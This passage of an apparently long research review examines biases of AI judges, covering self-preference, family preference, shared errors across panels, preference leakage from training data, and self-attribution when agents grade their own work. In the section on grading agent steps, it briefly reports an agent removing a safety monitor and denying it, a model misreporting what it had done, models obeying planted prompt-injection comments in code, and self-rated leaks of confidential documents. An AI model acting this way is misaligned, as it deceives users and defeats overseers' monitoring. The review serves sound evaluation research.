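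These checks show that general difficulty can't account for the whole gap. They don't show whether the judge favours its own work or misreads the task the same way when writing and grading, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. For comparisons between answers, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline, which counts as self-preference only how much more likely a judge is to vote for its own wrong answer than for one from a similarly capable model. This accounts for judges that vote badly on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answers, but a judge may still detect the other model's mistake and miss its own. A more decisive test would have GPT-5 grade its own faulty program and another model's program with the same fault. If GPT-5 passed both equally often, authorship would not be the cause.

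False credit inflates the score whether it comes from favouritism or a misreading. Disguising the author might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't prevent a misreading.

### Scoring formats and a five-family panel

Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval and the open-weight judges to compare ways of asking for a verdict. Self-preference was much stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it used a checklist, perhaps because it saw its own answer next to another model's. Self-preference was no weaker with checklists than with direct scoring. But every format showed the judge the same criteria, and a direct score was the fraction of them that the answer met. So the result is about the form of the verdict and can't show whether writing criteria down reduces the bias.

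Presenting one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than presenting them all together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure, but they didn't test this. In pairwise comparisons, however, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% when judges compared answers on separate dimensions instead of making one overall choice. The study paired answers whose quality scores from two other strong models differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale, so that neither answer deserved to win.

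Pombal and colleagues then combined the verdicts of one large judge from each family by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's programs was 4.2, compared with 20 for GPT-5 alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, most ratios also fell, but none of the changes could be distinguished from chance.

The remaining 4.2 can't come from GPT-5 alone, because it has only one of the five votes. At least two other judges must have accepted each GPT-5 failure that the panel wrongly passed. Some of GPT-5's mistakes do seem to be hard for other models to detect, and a majority vote can't correct the ones that most of the judges miss.

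Pombal and colleagues attribute the panel's benefit mainly to the accuracy of its members and, to a lesser extent, to the variety of their model families, but their regression doesn't establish this. Its outcome was the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their joint vote, and that average was higher for panels with more accurate members. For someone revising a checklist, their more useful finding is that self-preference fell when they dropped criteria on which the judges often disagreed.

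### Medical answers without a known right verdict

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, some about matters of judgement such as tone. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one per family, as a reference score. Six of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and four clearly below.

The ratios depend on the reference and on the models used for comparison. Each family has a vote in the reference, which can hide its members' shared bias. When the researchers left the judge's own family out of the reference, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. When they kept the original reference but compared each judge's answers only with those of models of similar quality, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95, Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and GPT-5's fell from 1.54 but was still 1.38.

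To measure the effect on final scores, the researchers calculated how far each judge's score for each model differed from the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100. This would not have changed its rank, since its reference score was already 8 points above the next model's, but it could change the ranking when scores are closer. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, the most of any judge. Six judges clearly overrated themselves on this measure, and four clearly underrated themselves.

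Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of Gemma's 10.9 points. Six other judges, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. A judge that often gives false credit helps weak models most, because they have the most unmet criteria.

Negative criteria were slightly more vulnerable to self-preference than positive ones. A judge overrates an answer on a negative criterion when it misses a fault. Pombal and colleagues estimated that the odds of overrating rose more for a judge's own answers on negative criteria than on positive ones, but only by a factor of 1.08 (plausible range about 1.01 to 1.16), so rewriting negative criteria as positive ones would remove little of the bias. The topic of the conversation made more difference, with a corresponding factor of about 2.2 for emergency referrals and 6.5 for communication, though the second estimate is very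 uncertain (range 1.1 to 38).

### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

A judge may favour models from its own family even if it never grades its own answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated this preference using four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own answers. One judge from each family compared all six pairs of candidates on 194 prompts, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

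The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But every comparison has one point to share out, so a strong family takes points from the rest whoever is judging. Awuni and colleagues write the average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from that particular judge. With four families, the obvious statistic for family $f$ works out as $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with preference. If one instead compares the support that the same candidate gets from its own family's judge and from the other three judges, $b_f$ cancels and leaves $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

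| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected lift | Obvious statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks neutral on the obvious statistic, although their corrected lifts are the same. They look different because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, the obvious statistic correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the candidates, so it mostly measured quality. The corrected lift averages 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4) and is positive for every family.

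The family effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took blind human verdicts into account. This check is imperfect, because the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The lift may understate the preference. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge named a different winner when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. This removes the effect of order, but also any family preference in those pairs.

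Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same principle with newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed this effect, which ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

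Written criteria made little difference to the bias. The judges scored each answer on five criteria before ranking, but when the researchers removed the criteria for a sample of 100 questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. Raw scores could hide the preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

Changes in rank aren't quite comparable between judges, though. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked them close to second on average, so they had almost no room to rise. Ansari and colleagues also haven't finished their physician review, so a judge that disagrees with the rest of the panel about its own answer could be right.

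### Exceptions and the size of the effect

Some earlier judges showed no preference for their relatives. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had trained raters score the answers of nine models to 596 prompts. They then modelled each judge's score for an answer of human-rated quality $S$ as

$$\text{score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{other terms}$$

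where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. The first two terms allow for a judge that is stricter than people or uses the scale differently, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ capture favouritism. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives'. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, and neither the Llama nor the Mistral family favoured its relatives.

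The method assumes that, self-preference aside, judges and people have the same preferences, for instance about how long an answer should be. If a judge favours long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, this will inflate the estimate of its self-preference. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues got nearly the same estimates when they controlled for length.

Picking a judge because its family appears on a list of exceptions would be a mistake, because the exceptions are specific to particular combinations of judge, task and measure. Llama 3 showed no family preference in that study, but Llama 3.1 showed a small one in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. In Pombal and colleagues' results, the two Llama 4 judges graded their own output more harshly than other models' output in medicine and more leniently in programming.

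A more capable judge isn't reliably fairer either. Chen and colleagues found that the bias shrank from 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But across 20 models, Yang and colleagues found that more capable judges often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. They excluded judges that couldn't recognise a clearly better answer; very small models may look biased partly because they judge badly in general. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before grading IFEval answers, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1 to about 1.6.

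Studies report self-preference as ratios, percentage points or places in a ranking, so no single figure summarises them, but most of the measured effects are modest. Apart from OpenAI's two judges on LiveCodeBench, no ratio in Pombal and colleagues' study exceeds 2.3, and most are below 1.2. Effects of this size seldom matter when one system is much better than another, but they do matter when systems are ranked closely, as many are. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found self-preference about as large as the 0.02-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Awuni and colleagues point out that neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, were typically 1.09 percentage points apart. The 6.7-point lift they found measures something different from this gap, so comparing the two gives only a rough sense of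 scale.

### Familiar writing as a cause

Judges can favour their own model family without being told which model wrote an answer. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking of 200 questions with the models' names visible. The average bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without them, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias in this test.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed that AI judges favour text that is familiar to them. Such text has low perplexity, meaning that the model can easily predict its words. The judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. This could also explain a preference for the judge's own model family, since models with similar training are likely to write in similar ways.

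Awuni and colleagues found supporting evidence. On average, a judge assigned each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice as high a probability in answers from related models as in answers from other families. When they added this advantage to their statistical model, the coefficient for shared family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because coefficients in such models can change merely because a variable was added. Some third factor might also make an answer both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred, or the judge may prefer the familiar text for its real merits. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

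An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to a causal test because it changed the style of the answers and kept their content nearly the same. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both competitors' answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Style therefore seems to account for a good part of these judges' bias, though some remained after the rewriting.

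Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the texts that each judge could predict most easily, the LiveCodeBench ratio for the nine open-weight judges was still 1.48. They also asked these judges whether they had written each program. For a judge's own programs, the ratio was 1.88 when it answered yes and 0.72 when it answered no. Self-preference is therefore associated with recognising one's own work, but recognition need not be the cause, because the features that identify the author may also be the ones the judge favours. That would also explain why adding a name had so little effect in the medical study.

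There is good evidence that judges often favour their own work and their family's, and fairly good evidence that familiar writing is one reason. We still don't know how much of the false credit comes from repeated mistakes, and GPT-5's result on LiveCodeBench can't settle it. This matters for agents because their run records may contain long passages of the model's own reasoning. The judges in all these studies graded finished answers or conversations, so the results don't show whether reading such reasoning makes a judge more biased. If judges do reward familiar writing, the bonus will differ between attempts by the same model and won't cancel out in training. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking for a similar reason, but they did not train a model to test this.

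## Errors that judges and agents share, and what mixed panels correct

A judge that shows no favouritism can still pass faulty work, because it won't mark down a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's repair relies on a library's sort function keeping tied records in their original order, which the library doesn't guarantee. A judge that makes the same false assumption will give the repair full credit for fixing the cause. It would give any other author's code the same credit, so hiding the author's name or changing the code's style would make no difference. A judge that makes fewer errors about the library would help, as would a test with tied records.

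### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

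A shared developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer on Helm. The regression there estimates that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models do. On Hugging Face the difference is only 5 points. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any link between them.

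They then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers wherever its own were wrong.

Raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of good models, since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

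$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected agreement between two models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts. For example, if two fully confident models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, independent mistakes would give an agreement of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.65$. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42.

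Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). They call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But an impartial judge with no answer key would produce the same pattern, because it can only check an answer against the one it would give.

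They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. However, the questions were all multiple-choice, and the measure assumes that independent mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, so one tempting wrong option can make unrelated models look similar.

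Newer judges also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini judges alone. They were more accurate than the open-weight judges, but their errors overlapped more. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

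Some of these shared errors may be errors in the benchmarks. If the official answer is wrong, all models that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. As models become more accurate, these items make up a larger share of their apparent errors. This probably inflates the trend, but it can't explain cases where a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

### The arithmetic of a panel

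An obvious remedy is to use several judges and take a majority vote, as Pombal and colleagues did with five families. Suppose that each of three judges misses 10% of an agent's faults. If their misses are independent, at least two of them miss the same fault with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

so the panel misses 2.8% of faults.

Now suppose that half of each judge's misses have a common cause. Then 5% of the faults are of a kind that no judge on the panel can see. Each judge misses the other 95% independently with probability $q = 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, which keeps its total at 10%. The panel misses

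$$0.05 + 0.95\,\bigl(3q^2(1-q) + q^3\bigr) \approx 0.058$$

or about 5.8% of faults. If all the misses have a common cause, the panel misses 10%, exactly like a single judge.

| Misses with a common cause | Correlation between two judges' errors | Three judges, majority vote | Nine judges, majority vote | Three judges, all must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.47 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
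| All | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Expanding a panel from three judges to nine almost eliminates misses if the judges' misses are independent. If half the misses have a common cause, the same expansion lowers the panel's miss rate only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and adding more similar judges can't lower it further. Frontier judges on RewardBench have a correlation of 0.42, which is close to the case where half the misses have a common cause.

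A stricter voting rule does not remove this limit either. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied juries that accept a generated database query only if every judge approves it. Requiring unanimity stops most of the bad queries that judges miss independently, but not those they miss because of a shared error. It also rejects more sound queries. If three judges each independently reject 10% of sound queries, together they reject 27%.

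Optimisation makes the shared misses more important. For example, an agent's runs might contain 1,000 faults before training, 50 of them invisible to the whole panel. The panel misses those 50 and about 8 of the others, a miss rate of 5.8%. Training then reduces the 950 visible faults by 90%, because they usually lose points, but does not reduce the invisible ones, because they don't affect the score. Of the 145 faults that remain, the panel misses about 51, or 35%. The agent's work is much better and the judges are no worse, but the miss rate measured before training no longer applies.

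The problem is worse if a fault the judges can't see also earns points, because training then makes it more common. For example, a check that tests nothing may satisfy a criterion with less work than a real check. An agent that shares the judges' misconceptions will also produce more of these invisible faults from the start. A miss rate measured on planted faults or on other models' work can therefore be far too low.

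### What panels achieve in practice

The case for panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models from different families (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. On one, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel's scores also differed less from human scores than any single judge's did, and it cost at most one-seventh as much as GPT-4.

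Only part of this advantage came from voting. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on that dataset from 0.627 to 0.725, and Haiku alone reached 0.749. Haiku also beat the panel on another dataset. The panel of three was therefore about as good as its best member, which is still useful if nobody knows in advance which member is best.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. Nine judges from seven families labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared the labels with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

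$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

An average of $k$ correlated votes is as noisy as an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. On the main dataset, the average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be predicted to get about 94% right. On two other datasets of the same kind and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges on the main dataset agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted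 for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

Ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the result. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the better answer is fixed. Some of the shared errors may still be defensible readings, because a human majority is a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences.

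Mixing model families helped very little in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found a wider difference, with 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Its panel was worth only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

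The number of effective votes also depends on what the panel is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*) ran 32 judges on sentence tasks from the same collection and again found about two effective votes when counting only right and wrong answers. When they measured how well the spread of the judges' votes matched the spread of human opinion, the panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 people.

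Choosing different judges for a panel worked better than adding more. For panels of five and seven, Li, Yu and Li started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This increased their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The low correlation between frontier and open-weight judges on RewardBench also supports choosing judges that differ. A weaker judge can contribute more than another strong one if it fails on different items, but finding such a judge requires a sample with trusted human labels.

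Panel membership also affects ordinary comparisons. In the four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

Asking one model several times is a poor substitute for a panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, drew repeated verdicts from single judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons. The correlation between errors in a judge's repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

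In the same audit, pairs of judges debated their verdicts for up to three rounds. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate may have done little more than let the stronger judge prevail. Pairs of the strongest judges gained 5 points at most. All these gains are uncertain because the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened. Yang, Hou and Yang therefore don't attribute them to debate.

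### A bias that different judges may have in common

Agreement between judges from different companies can also hide a shared difference from human judgement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own behaviour. The answers fell into five traits, such as caution and wordiness. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same models. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the replies on the five traits, but none rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 of these replies.

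For one trait, responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated much more strongly with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). This trait covers how well a model adapts to the user, organises its answers and engages with the request. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the correlation with the judges' ratings. Developers may train their models towards similar ideas of a helpful assistant, which could influence both how a model describes itself and how it rates others.

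Using judges from three companies did not prevent this, and checking whether the judges agreed with one another would not have revealed it. But the evidence is thin, because the pattern appeared in only one of five traits, with only 25 models, and the test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.04 without correction for multiple tests. Contreras calls the result suggestive. People and judges also agreed fairly well about responsiveness (0.59). Random error in the human ratings does not fully explain the low figure of 0.18, since correcting for unreliability raises it only to 0.26.

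An agent's closing message also describes its own conduct. If judges from several developers give such descriptions more weight than people do, a mixed panel would reward a reassuring report along with the work. However, Contreras tested a questionnaire answered in a separate conversation, not a message attached to a run, and the two are quite different.

### When the judge's relatives supplied the training data

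A judge and an agent can also become related through training data. Developers often train a smaller model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger one, and the student picks up some of the stronger model's habits. If the stronger model or a relative of it later judges the student, it may overrate the student's work. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

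GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B were trained on each set of answers. The three source models then judged these students against each other. To calculate the leakage score for two sources, a student's average win rate under both judges is subtracted from its win rate under its own source. The difference is then expressed as a percentage of that average. If a student wins half its comparisons on average, a score of 23.6% means it wins about 62% when its own source is the judge and 38% when the other source is.

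The table shows the scores for Mistral students trained on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini, or a descendant of either.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

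The second row shows that the preference can pass through an intermediate model with little loss. This makes it hard for a developer to choose an unrelated judge, because few companies say where all their training data came from. GPT-4o isn't an independent judge of an agent built on a Mistral model if the agent learned from GPT-4o's answers, even though the two models come from different families.

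The leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, but this doesn't prove that the two judges graded their students fairly. The score depends on a difference between the judges, so it would also be near zero if both gave higher grades for the same features and overrated the same student.

Leakage depended heavily on how the student was trained. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the researchers first trained the students on human-written answers and then used the source models only to choose between pairs of answers. It rose steadily with the share of model-written data in the training mix, with no safe threshold. Leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematical ones.

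The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the source of the training data 82% of the time, so the students had kept some recognisable traits. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced leakage almost as much.

A panel can outvote this bias if most of its members have no connection with the training data. Remedies for a single judge are less dependable. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several on human-labelled comparisons involving models trained on GPT-4's output, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured these models than their competitors. The difference was 17.8 percentage points at first. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate set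 of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

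## Grading the steps an agent took

Even a panel of unrelated judges will reach the wrong verdict if they all believe the same false account of the work. Process grading can help because the judge sees how the agent reached its result. It can catch a refund of the right amount that skipped the eligibility check, or a bug fix that passes a test only because the agent special-cased that test's input. But only part of the run record comes from the software that runs the agent, which logs each command and its result. The agent writes the rest, including its reasoning, progress notes and closing report, so a judge that gives credit for claims in that text is relying on the agent's own account of its work.

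An agent's account of what it did is sometimes false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that removed a safety monitor during routine engineering work and denied it when the user asked. According to an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

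### Self-attribution bias

An agent is the most convenient judge of its own work. A developer can ask a coding agent to review its own patch in the same conversation, which is simple to set up and avoids processing the earlier text again. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this setup makes the review worse. They had a model rate the same action when it appeared in different places in the conversation.

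In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user message at the start of a new conversation, with no sign of who had produced it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. Self-attribution bias is the model's tendency to rate an action more favourably in the last two formats than in the baseline.

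The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not every model in every test. In the first coding test, the models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be common. In the second, they planted comments in the code that posed as maintainers' instructions and asked for something insecure. They kept only the patches in which a model had obeyed, then asked models to rate the patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. The other tests used 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, many involving scam emails, and a simulated company where a model with access to email could leak confidential documents.

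For the SWE-bench patches, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. Their measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{works}} > r_{\text{broken}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{works}} = r_{\text{broken}})$$

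When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, on a scale where random rating scores 0.5 and perfect rating scores 1. The ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, compared with about 8 and 11 in the other two formats, which presented the patch as the model's own work.

The scores separated working patches from broken ones less well because the broken patches gained more. In training, this uneven bonus would not cancel out, and it would narrow the difference in reward between good and bad attempts.

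In one of the security tests, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions. Some ratings in the email simulation reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

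Simply telling a model who had written a patch changed its ratings little. When the researchers kept the baseline format but attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody in particular, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and found no consistent trend in the bias.

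The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The computer-use scenarios were an exception, because ratings shifted even though the researchers had written the actions in advance. In a test with prepared essays, seven of the ten models rated essays more harshly on average when the essays appeared as their own, so the effect isn't a general leniency towards work labelled as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues suggest that generating an action acts as a commitment that influences the later judgement, but they leave the mechanism to future research.

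Developers should open a new conversation for the judge and supply the run record as material from the user. Anthropic's grader for agent drafts works this way, in a separate context window. Developers who use follow-up questions instead should test them on the agent's own fresh output. A judge could appear almost perfect on a fixed set of examples by other authors, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on GPT-5's patches. A developer who set a pass mark from that test would let through more broken work than expected.

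A judge working in a new conversation can still share errors with the agent, even if its AUROC is high. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a judge that adds three points to every patch's rating keeps the same AUROC but passes more broken patches at a fixed pass mark. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short tasks. They did not study runs of many turns or runs in which software summarizes the agent's earlier history. Only the SWE-bench test had a reliable right answer for each patch in both the baseline and self-attributing formats. In the email simulation, a changed rating shows that the format affects the judge, but it does not by itself show which rating was correct.

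### Damaged run records

A judge in a new conversation still has to notice what went wrong. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a way to test this without human labels. The tester takes a correct record of an agent's run, damages a copy and asks the judge which of the two is better. The judge sees each pair in both orders, to reveal whether it favours whichever record comes first.

KC defines nine kinds of damage. They differ in what a judge would have to compare in order to notice them.

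| Damage to the record | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| One argument of a tool call is changed | The task and the result of the call |
| One tool's name is replaced with another's | The purpose of the step |
| A call to an invented tool is inserted | A list of the tools that exist |
| A required argument is missing | The tool's specification |
| A meaningless argument is added | The tool's specification |
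| An intermediate step is missing | Later steps that use information from nowhere |
| A tool's result is altered | Later steps, or a second call to the tool |
| The run stops halfway | The task |
| Repeated steps pad out the run | Earlier steps with the same content |

The padded records test whether a judge prefers a longer run for its length alone. KC predicts that judges good at comparing texts may still overlook wrong arguments if the run reads smoothly. But the paper reports no results for any of the nine kinds of damage, so it doesn't show which ones judges miss.

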